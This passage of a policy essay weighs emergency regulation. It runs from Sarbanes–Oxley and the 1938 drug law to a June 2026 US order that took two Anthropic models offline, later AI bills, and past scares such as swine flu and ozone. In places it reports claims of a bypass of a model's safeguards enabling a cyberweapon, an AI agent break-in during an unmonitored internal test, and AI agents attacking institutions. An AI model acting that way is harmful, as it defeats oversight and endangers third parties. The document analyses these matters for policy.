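Romano warns that mistakes made in a crisis tend to last. Congress took more than 60 years to repeal the Glass–Steagall Act, the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. A repeal has to get past committees, both chambers and the president, just as a new law does. Companies that have paid to comply may also come to like a rule that keeps out competitors. Lloyd Blankfein, then head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, said in 2015 that regulation could act as "a bit of a moat around our business".

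John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, sees the opposite danger, that reform will be weakened once the crisis has passed. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), he argues that serious financial reform can pass only after a crash. Banks are few, rich and organised, while the investors and taxpayers who would benefit from reform are many and scattered. A crisis briefly makes the public angry enough to overcome the banks' advantage. Then attention fades, regulators write weak rules and enforce them half-heartedly, and Congress eventually cuts back the law. Coffee calls this pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He accepts that crisis laws contain mistakes but says they "are usually quickly eliminated".

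His main example is the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis of 2008. Its supporters prevailed only for a time. Commercial banks and their trade groups spent $55 million on lobbying in the year it passed and $61 million in each of the next two (Type Investigations, 2013). Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, describes how regulators drafted elaborate limits on bonuses that reward bankers for taking risks but never adopted them, and how Congress in 2018 raised the Act's threshold for close supervision of banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Gould and Van Loo (2025), in *Legislating for the Future*, attribute the broad support for that change to a campaign by medium-sized banks.

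Coffee thought that the $50 billion threshold had probably been too low and that $250 billion might be too high. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. Its managers had made bad bets on interest rates, but the Federal Reserve, in its own review, partly blamed the looser rules and lighter supervision.

Coffee's theory is easier to illustrate than to test, because people can call the same later change to a law erosion or correction, depending on whether they support the law. He traces the cycle back to Britain's Bubble Act, which he presents as a response to the stock market crash of 1720, but Parliament passed the Act in June of that year, before the crash. He also concedes that the American laws of the 1930s stayed largely untouched for half a century, which supports Romano's view.

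Their accounts fit together better if one looks at individual provisions. This is what happened to the main parts of Sarbanes–Oxley:

| Provision | Evidence | What happened to it by 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| **Consulting ban** | Most studies found no problem to solve | Still in force |
| **Fully independent audit committees** | Most studies found no benefit | Still in force |
| **New board to oversee auditors** | Many weak auditors left the market | Survived a Supreme Court case almost intact |
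| **Auditor's check on internal controls** | Expensive, especially for small companies, but reporting improved | The board relaxed it in 2007; Congress exempted the smallest companies in 2010 and gave most newly listed ones up to five years from 2012 |

Congress and regulators cut back the provision that cost companies the most, even though there was better evidence for it than for the consulting ban. This is consistent with organised opposition deciding which rules survive. Bad rules can therefore last, as Romano argues, and useful ones can be weakened, as Coffee argues. We can't assume that Congress and regulators will eventually remove a hurried law's mistakes and keep the rest.

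Gould and Van Loo apply Coffee's side of the argument to future dangers, including AI. They conclude that Congress is more likely to do too little than too much, because its members face re-election soon, and the costs of a rule fall on companies now while its benefits are distant and uncertain. They infer this from legislators' incentives and don't measure it, but the inference is reasonable. It weakens the advice to wait for calm, because if Congress regulates only when people are alarmed, waiting would in practice mean passing no law.

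### A law that was ready

The American drug law of 1938 is the best example of a crisis producing a good rule. Since 1906 federal law had banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines, but it did not require companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1933 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a complete replacement, and supporters introduced a bill in the Senate. Makers of patent medicines fought it, and the bill and its successors spent five years in Congress.

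In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid version of an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison related to antifreeze. The company had checked the product's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the medicine only because it was sold as an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol, and it had none.

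Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June. The act required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object within a set period, the company could sell the drug.

Most of the Act came from the earlier bills, so, like much of Sarbanes–Oxley, it had been proposed before the crisis that led to its passage. But legislators had debated it for five years, and the FDA already had the chemists and inspectors to enforce it. After the deaths, legislators added a requirement, missing from the original bill, that sellers show a drug was safe before selling it. This closely addressed the cause of the deaths, because a simple test on animals would have revealed the poison.

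One success, chosen because it was a success, can't show how often prepared laws work. It does suggest asking whether an emergency proposal would have prevented the event that prompted it, or limited the damage. The ban on executive loans would not have stopped Enron's accounting fraud. Representative Lieu's kill switch would have done little about the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI could already stop its agents but didn't know what they were doing. A duty to monitor internal tests would have done more, because OpenAI had suitable software but wasn't using it on these tests.

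### Repairs and their weaknesses

Applying a hurried rule only to the largest companies or the most dangerous activities limits the damage if the rule is wrong, but any threshold gives people a reason to stay below it. Coates and Srinivasan cite evidence that some companies held down their market value to remain under the $75 million threshold in Sarbanes–Oxley. An AI developer could likewise stay below a threshold based on computing power or revenue.

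Legislators can also leave the details to an agency that can change them. A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2013) blamed the cycle of tightening and loosening on Congress's habit of writing fixed rules for conditions that keep changing. The audit board's 2007 revision, for example, cut costs without a new law. But an agency under pressure from industry can loosen a good rule just as easily. Gould and Van Loo therefore want Congress to set minimum standards that agencies can raise but not lower, along with automatic triggers that update a law as conditions change. Romano would object that a minimum set in a panic may itself be wrong, and then only Congress could lower it.

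A third approach is to schedule a review. Romano suggests that an outside committee of academics, investors and industry representatives examine the evidence and report to Congress, because an agency will rarely recommend giving up its own powers. That evidence is easier to gather if rules take effect in stages. If Congress had introduced Sarbanes–Oxley that way, as airports did with baggage screening, Coates and Srinivasan might have been able to tell whether it worked. But staging has a serious drawback when the risk is catastrophic, because the companies covered last remain a danger until the rules apply to them.

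A review is easy to ignore, so Romano would combine it with a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. She admits that fixed dates are inflexible and that renewals add to Congress's workload. The larger problem is that legislators may renew a rule out of habit or let it lapse because of lobbying, with little regard for whether it worked.

The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks, contained 16 surveillance powers due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed only in 2020. By contrast, Congress let a 1994 ban on many semi-automatic weapons expire at the end of its ten-year limit. Polls in 2004 showed that most Americans wanted to keep the ban, but the gun lobby opposed renewal. The security agencies backed the surveillance powers, while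 the weapons ban's supporters were a large but scattered public, the kind of group Coffee expects to lose.

A sunset clause moves the decisive vote from a time when the public is paying attention to a time when it probably isn't. For AI, sunset clauses therefore suit expensive restrictions based on disputed facts, such as a halt to development, better than they suit a duty to report incidents. If the halt and the reporting duty expired on the same day, the companies that wanted both to end would also hold most of the evidence about whether to renew them.

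## The June 2026 order against two AI models, and the laws proposed since

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter that barred foreign nationals from using either one. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic made commitments to the government.

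The June 2026 order is the clearest case so far of emergency regulation of AI. Unlike the reactor closures in Japan and Germany, it ended after 18 days, so any mistake was brief. But the government kept reviewing new models before their release, and by December Congress and California were both considering laws that would give officials a regular power to stop a model.

### The letter and its legal basis

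American agencies normally publish a proposed rule and collect public comments before it takes effect. Export-control officials can skip these steps by sending a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a licence for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the government had never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. A Biden-era rule had briefly put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

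It is less obvious what Anthropic exports when someone in Paris asks Fable a question than what a company exports when it ships chips abroad. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three possibilities. The first is the model's weights, which fit export law best. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The second is the model's answers, which might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. The third is access to the running model, which the order seemed to cover. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it.

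Rozenshtein thought the legal authority plausible, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* then found several problems with the order's legal basis. Commerce had cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered nearly all foreigners and didn't explain what military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology, and Fable users get answers without seeing the weights or the code.

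Commerce could reply that access amounts to release, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay's answer is that the regulations already cover a similar case. They don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can, with effort, work back from the program to its source code. The company Legion Legaltech made related arguments in a lawsuit on 23 June, eleven days into the eighteen-day order.

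### Two accounts of the facts

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case, as reported by Rozenshtein. Sacks said that a "highly credible" partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown it could get around Fable's safeguards, and that the bypass made it possible to get a cyberweapon working. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and when it refused, they reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort. He thought the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

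Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the letter had not explained the security concern and the government had offered only verbal evidence. According to the statement, Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before its release, and no tester had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities.

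Both accounts come from interested parties. Anthropic was quickly losing customers, and its relations with the administration were already bad because the Pentagon had blacklisted it earlier in the year and the two were still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order by saying each passing day proved the Pentagon right. But if the partner was Amazon, its alarm deserves some weight, because an investor in Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate a flaw in the company's product.

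The two sides may also have seen different evidence. Nobody had told Anthropic what the order was based on, but the company said it had reviewed a report that it "believed" to be the basis. If officials had seen a more worrying demonstration, both descriptions could be honest.

### Was the order proportionate?

Keeping foreign attackers from using an AI model as a weapon is plainly a legitimate aim. It is harder to judge whether the order was suitable, necessary and balanced, as the proportionality test also requires.

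Whether the order was suitable depends on what else attackers could use. Taking Fable offline reduced the danger if it offered them something they couldn't get elsewhere. But if GPT-5.5 was just as useful to them, they could have switched within minutes, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Suppose the shutdown cost $500 million and a serious cyberattack would have cost $50 billion (both figures are invented). If the shutdown halved the risk of such an attack, it was worth its cost as long as the risk over those 18 days would otherwise have been at least 2%. If it removed only a twentieth, because attackers had other models, the risk would have had to be at least 20%.

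The order's wording also fit the legal tool it used better than the danger it was meant to address. As written, it let American criminals keep using both models. They lost access only because Anthropic had to switch the models off for everybody.

The government's best argument that the order was necessary is that it tried something milder first. It says it asked Anthropic to fix the flaw and ordered the shutdown only when the company refused, which is the right sequence. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its statement, so the public has only the government's word for it. Even after a refusal, officials had options short of barring every foreigner. They could have limited the models to approved partners, as they soon did with another company's model, or confined the ban to the military-intelligence users named in the regulation they cited. They could at least have exempted the Anthropic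 employees who might have had to repair the flaw. The order was unnecessary if Anthropic would have made its later commitments anyway, but the pressure achieved something if the company made them only because its best models were offline.

The order placed a large burden on people who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It also pointed out that defenders use the ability in question every day to keep systems safe. Any defenders who had started using Fable or Mythos to look for flaws in their own software had to stop. But if other models can do the same work, as Anthropic says, defenders could switch to them as easily as attackers could. That would make the order seem less useful, but also less of a burden on defenders. They would have lost more on tasks that only Mythos 5 could do.

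Anthropic also objected more broadly that a rule requiring a model's recall over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. It suspects that no developer can currently make a model whose safeguards nobody can bypass. It is unclear whether the government was applying such a rule, because it never published one.

Haste and secrecy can be defended. If the danger was as serious as Sacks said, a month of public comment would have been too slow, and publishing the flaw would have helped attackers. But officials could have stated their standard without revealing the flaw. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce for its legal authority, technical evaluations, review process and criteria, according to the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).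 An independent laboratory could also try the same method on several models in private, then publish only whether Fable had been much more dangerous than the rest. Until someone does something like this, outsiders cannot judge whether the danger justified a shutdown. Even so, the order was broader than its stated purpose required and gave no reasons that the company could answer.

### Approval without a law

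In the next case, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners, whose names it shared with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress quotes that report and sees this as a formal practice of government approval for new frontier models.

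Review before release was officially voluntary, and by August the administration had an executive order providing for it. But in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the Office of Senator Gillibrand, senators complained that many questions about the order remained open and asked for a framework in law. OpenAI may have cooperated willingly, but it had just watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market and knew what could happen if it didn't cooperate.

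An informal arrangement like this can work well while both sides are reasonable. It adapts quickly, and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 was much milder than the order against Anthropic. But nobody can check whether officials treat companies alike. Rozenshtein concluded in June that Congress would have to set standards and a process if the government meant to switch models on and off. Anthropic wanted this too. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

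### The proposals of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that would create such a process. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published separate recommendations on 18 November.

| Proposal | When officials could step in | Who tests the models | Who can stop one | Status in early December |
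|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act**, revised | A model is dangerous | Independent organisations | Federal government | Bill led by a Democrat, Lori Trahan |
| **MONITOR Act** | Before every release of an advanced model | Independent organisations | Federal government, by refusing approval | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff on 3 December |
| **SAFE AI Act** | A model seems unacceptably dangerous before deployment, or poses a "serious and immediate danger" | Government evaluators inside the companies | Secretary of Commerce | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
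| **California** | An emergency in which a company won't contain its system | Independent testers | State officials | Recommendations, followed by bills |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan introduced the first version on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It came out of the Great American AI Act, a much longer discussion draft that was then seven weeks old. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, developers would have had 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds of incident the bill listed didn't require anyone to have been harmed. California's current law also lists four kinds, but only one of them doesn't require harm. The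 July bill would therefore have largely fixed the fault that Gomez and colleagues found in existing rules, which is that they apply only once harm is confirmed.

The July version would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, while the revised bill would not override stronger state laws. Obernolte was still in talks about the revised bill in December but had not signed on. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer whose model is blocked could more easily argue that it had broken no rule, and officials would have more discretion to decide case by case.

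The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a licensing system that would in effect make the administration's current practice official. Developers would have to show that their models were safe, as drug companies have had to do for new drugs since 1938, rather than leaving officials to discover dangers and react to them. But approval would not have prevented the dispute in June, because the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release and the bypass still came as a surprise. A licensing system also needs rules for handling flaws found after release.

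The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The break-in at Hugging Face came from an internal test that included an unreleased model, so a bill that covers only public releases would not have applied to that test. Developers would have to meet government safety standards and would be liable if their models took unintended actions against outsiders. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

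In June, the two sides disagreed about the facts, and nobody neutral had seen the evidence. Evaluators inside the companies would have helped most with that problem. But most of the Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, which is a long time when developers replace their models every few months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those parts would begin in September 2028.

The emergency power is the exception, because the Commerce Secretary would get it almost at once. It is sensible to have this power early, but for about a year and a half the Secretary could halt a model before most of the system for testing models existed. The decision would rest on whatever evidence was available, as it did in June, though this time Congress would have authorised it and defined the danger. The easiest fix would be to start the evaluators' work early, even if the standards took longer.

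### California's recommendations

Newsom's proposals came from an executive order in September, after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and companies. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) also mentions apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. State officials took about two months, which left time to consult four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. That was quicker than the 1938 drug law, which spent five years in Congress, but far slower than the June order.

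The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out three main proposals:

- **Standards and testing.** The state would set minimum safety standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- **Emergency shutdown.** Companies would have to report more incidents and keep a verified plan for shutting their models down. In an emergency the state could order an immediate shutdown.
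- **Limits on self-improvement.** The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This condition is good because it makes officials try containment, the milder measure, first. Under it, the two sides in June would also have had to establish whether Anthropic had refused anything. Like Representative Lieu's kill switch, the shutdown power does little about an incident the company hasn't noticed, so it depends on the reporting and testing that come with it.

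California has also started building the institutions that would do the testing. Newsom had recently signed one law that sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models and another that creates a register of AI auditors. In his order, he told agencies to put both into effect quickly. If legislators later approve the shutdown power, the state may already have independent assessors who can judge whether a model is dangerous.

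Supporters describe the limit on self-improvement differently. The governor's office calls it a power to cap, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called it a ban, in comments collected by Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The difference matters because a ban takes effect whatever the evidence, while officials with a power to cap must decide when to use it and can relax the limit later.

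Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, and the first bills arrived on 7 December. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews two of them. AB 1 would strengthen the state's existing law on frontier models. SB 27 would limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for further AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, supports both, but he says that a year ago he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27, for fear that the state would carry it out badly or too aggressively. He now thinks that self-improving AI may be less than a year away and that the risk of a badly run law is worth taking. In terms of the expected-loss test, he has raised p without becoming more confident about C. Someone who expects self-improving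 AI to take another ten years would have good reason to hold his earlier view.

### Appeals and end dates

A good trigger does little for a company that can't challenge a mistaken order in time. When the SAFE AI Act's sponsors announced it, they promised "due process" along with "targeted emergency authority" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). For a shutdown, due process would have to mean a hearing within days, because an ordinary lawsuit takes months, and by then the model may be obsolete. The hearing could be closed to the public, so that officials could show a judge or an expert panel how someone had got around the safeguards without revealing the method more widely.

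The end date matters just as much, because an official who has shut something down takes a personal risk by reopening it. If an emergency order lapsed after two or three weeks unless officials justified it, they would have to gather evidence while it was in force. The public is less likely to stop paying attention before a renewal vote over a few weeks than over five years, so that objection to sunset clauses is weaker here. The standing rules on testing and reporting need to last longer, because companies would have little reason to invest in complying with rules that expired as fast as a shutdown order.

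### The case for lighter rules

Some people who want a federal law would still leave out most of this. The senators who wrote to the administration in August wanted a predictable process that helped American companies compete. They argued that clear standards encourage people to build and use trusted American models, and that customers have reason to go elsewhere if the government is unpredictable. Rozenshtein likewise thought a long ban on Fable could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, and that controls on foreign staff would drive away talent.

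Others want a single national set of rules. The Foundation for American Innovation called the July version of the FRONTIER Act unusually promising. That version would have overridden new state laws on auditing and disclosure but mostly left states free to regulate how people use AI. The Great American AI Act would go further and suspend state and local laws on the development of AI models for three years, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports. A company that has to pass different tests in several states may spend more on paperwork than on safety. But suspending state laws for that long would be reckless unless Congress had adequately replaced them, and so far it has passed none of its own bills.

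The limits of current safety tests are a better argument for caution. A binding standard depends on reliable tests, and METR's reviewers doubted that even Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. A standard that developers can meet without being safe costs money and gives people false reassurance. This concern favours the revised FRONTIER Act, which would gather test results before anyone turned them into requirements. It is a weaker argument against reporting duties or outside testing, because regulators would learn from them which standards work.

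In October, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill to legislators, which Politico published. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. He thought the company had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Having just lost its two best models for 18 days, Anthropic understandably wants to limit the power used to take them away. But it is also one of the companies that power is meant to restrain, so legislators should discount its advice on this point.

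The June order also weakens the usual case for light rules, which assumes that the government can't block models unless Congress creates a power to do so. The Commerce Department acted under a 2018 export-control law that hardly anyone had expected it to use on a chatbot. Unless Congress or the courts limit that law, officials could do the same thing again under a light statute with no blocking power, without having to publish a standard or show their evidence.

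## How past technology scares turned out

Nobody will know for years whether the AI bills of late 2026 were wise. Older technology scares have had time to play out, so we can compare what people feared with what they did, what it cost and what happened.

| Scare | What people feared | What they did | What it cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA**, from 1973 | New germs escaping from laboratories | Paused some experiments, then worked under strict guidelines | Slower research, on which nobody has put a reliable figure | No documented harm to the public |
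| **Ozone depletion**, from 1974 | Industrial gases thinning the ozone layer | Signed a treaty in 1987 and kept tightening it | About $235 billion worldwide, by one estimate | Severe loss over Antarctica, now slowly reversing |
| **Swine flu**, 1976 | A pandemic, perhaps as bad as that of 1918 | Vaccinated about 45 million Americans | Over $200 million and several hundred cases of a nerve disorder | The virus never spread |
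| **Y2K**, up to 2000 | Computers failing everywhere at once | Checked and rewrote software | $200 to $500 billion worldwide | Few failures, mostly minor |

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford combined DNA from a virus that can cause tumours with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague worried that living bacteria might pick up the tumour genes and then infect laboratory workers. Berg couldn't rule this out, so he held off on putting the combined DNA into bacteria.

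In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, and as far as anyone knows they all complied. The following February about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and recommended that the work resume under strict rules. According to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), people feared at the time that harmless microbes might become resistant to antibiotics, start making toxins or cause cancer.

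The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most recombinant DNA research, issued its guidelines in 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes them in detail. Each kind of experiment required a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and exit showers, and a level of biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. At the middle level of biological containment, only one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside.

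The NIH soon loosened its rules on recombinant DNA research (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). By 1978 it had found the guidelines needlessly restrictive and added a procedure for changing them. It had to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in an open meeting. In January 1980 the NIH relaxed the rules for many experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. But when two scientists proposed making all the guidelines voluntary, the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

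Berg and Singer report that biologists did millions of experiments over 20 years without any documented hazard to public health. Both helped to organise the Asilomar meeting, so they have an interest in presenting it as prudent, but few people dispute the safety record.

Recombinant DNA was a false alarm, but the response was not clearly an overreaction. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, studied the episode as a possible model for AI safety. She points out that the scientists who urged caution didn't necessarily think a disaster was more likely than not. She found no strong evidence that a disaster had been close, but also no strong argument for safety that the scientists should have seen in advance. The pause lasted about seven months, and the precautions improved laboratory safety in general, because many newcomers to the field had never learned to handle germs.

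It is less clear that the rules would have worked if the danger had been real. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. Grace gives the example of dangerous germs that escape about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an escape. The precautions halve the harm if each escape gives people a stomach ache, but if a single escape would end civilisation, they only delay that by about a month.

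The guidelines were easy to correct partly because the people who wanted them relaxed were also producing the evidence about safety. That could have gone badly if the evidence had been less clear. The organisers of Asilomar deliberately kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. An essay reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that the meeting's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. That idea is a much more doubtful model to copy than a timetable for revising rules.

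### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In early 1976 an influenza virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One of them died after a forced march. Experts had reason to expect worse, because new flu strains tended to appear in small numbers at the end of one season and return in force the next. A popular theory also held that pandemics arrived about every eleven years, which made one nearly due. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, with a budget of about $137 million.

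Given the information available, it was reasonable to act. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reports that the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 cost the United States about $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, the $137 million programme passed the expected-loss test when the chance of a pandemic was above about 4% for one like 1957, or 7% for one like 1968. Nearly everyone the government consulted thought a pandemic was less likely than not, but a probability far below 50% was enough to justify the spending.

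The mistake was to decide on making the vaccine and on injecting people at the same time. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *Reflections*, part of their study of the affair for the US health secretary, point out that only the decision to manufacture was urgent, because drug companies grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. The decision to start injecting people could have waited, but David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), put both into one memorandum with a two-week deadline.

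One member of the CDC's advisory committee suggested storing the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Neustadt and Fineberg think the people running any such programme should have to say what evidence would make them change course, and to what. Sencer faced that question, but the committee never answered it. By the summer, the case for the programme was weaker. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and an American study of monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. No further outbreak had occurred anywhere, but the programme went ahead.

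Health workers vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. Then doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. According to the Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Do Vaccines Cause Guillain-Barré Syndrome?*, vaccinated adults were 9.5 times as likely to develop it. That is about one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, or about 450 among 45 million people. The vaccine would have prevented far more suffering than this in a real pandemic, but without one it had no benefit to offset the harm. The government stopped the programme on 16 December. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, the government paid $83 million in compensation, and Sencer lost his job.

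Thirty years later, Sencer and the programme's manager, Millar, defended it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argue that officials should prefer doing too much to doing too little if people might die. They objected to storing the vaccine because flu might spread faster than health workers could give the injections. In 1957, health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before the big outbreaks began. This is a serious objection, but some state officials who had doubted the plan told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated their people within two months of a second outbreak. Neustadt and Fineberg would have made the injections depend on a trigger that everyone could understand, such as another outbreak of a given size. Even Sencer and Millar accept that the decision to begin vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix is open to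 serious question.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly break down near the ground. They drift upwards for years until strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom, which then reacts with ozone:

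**Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂**

**ClO + O → Cl + O₂**

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Scientists were surer of the mechanism than of how much ozone would disappear. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, more than 16% in 1979 and 2 to 4% in 1984. Someone who wanted to wait for more certainty could have cited the drop in 1984 as evidence that the problem was shrinking. Then in 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The models had not predicted this because they left out reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds.

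The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when cheap substitutes were available. Restricting other uses took longer. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They signed it about two weeks before scientists announced the aircraft measurements that firmly tied the Antarctic ozone loss to chlorine. The treaty also required a scientific review at least every four years, starting in 1990. After those reviews, governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

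Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to VOA's *Hole in Ozone Layer Healing, UN-Led Study Shows*. The US atmospheric agency NOAA reports that ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. *Global Benefits and Costs of the Montreal Protocol*, a 1997 study for the Canadian government, estimated the treaty's cost up to 2060 at $235 billion and its benefits to fisheries, farming and materials at $459 billion. The benefits figure does not include the more than 300,000 deaths from skin cancer that the study estimated the treaty would prevent.

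Thirteen years passed between the warning that CFCs could damage the ozone layer and the treaty to limit them, though people often cite ozone as the model of a timely response. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, which is one reason the ozone layer over Antarctica won't recover until the 2060s. Acting sooner would have meant relying on estimates that kept changing and that turned out to be too low for Antarctica, where the damage was worst.

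### Y2K and the preparedness paradox

Early programmers saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. By the late 1990s many people expected payrolls, lifts, air navigation and other systems to fail on 1 January 2000, and some expected the end of civilisation. Governments and companies spent between $200 billion and $500 billion on repairs, about $100 billion of it in the United States, according to *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, an article from shortly after the date. Almost nothing went wrong, and the article's examples of failures include a $91,000 late fee for a rented video.

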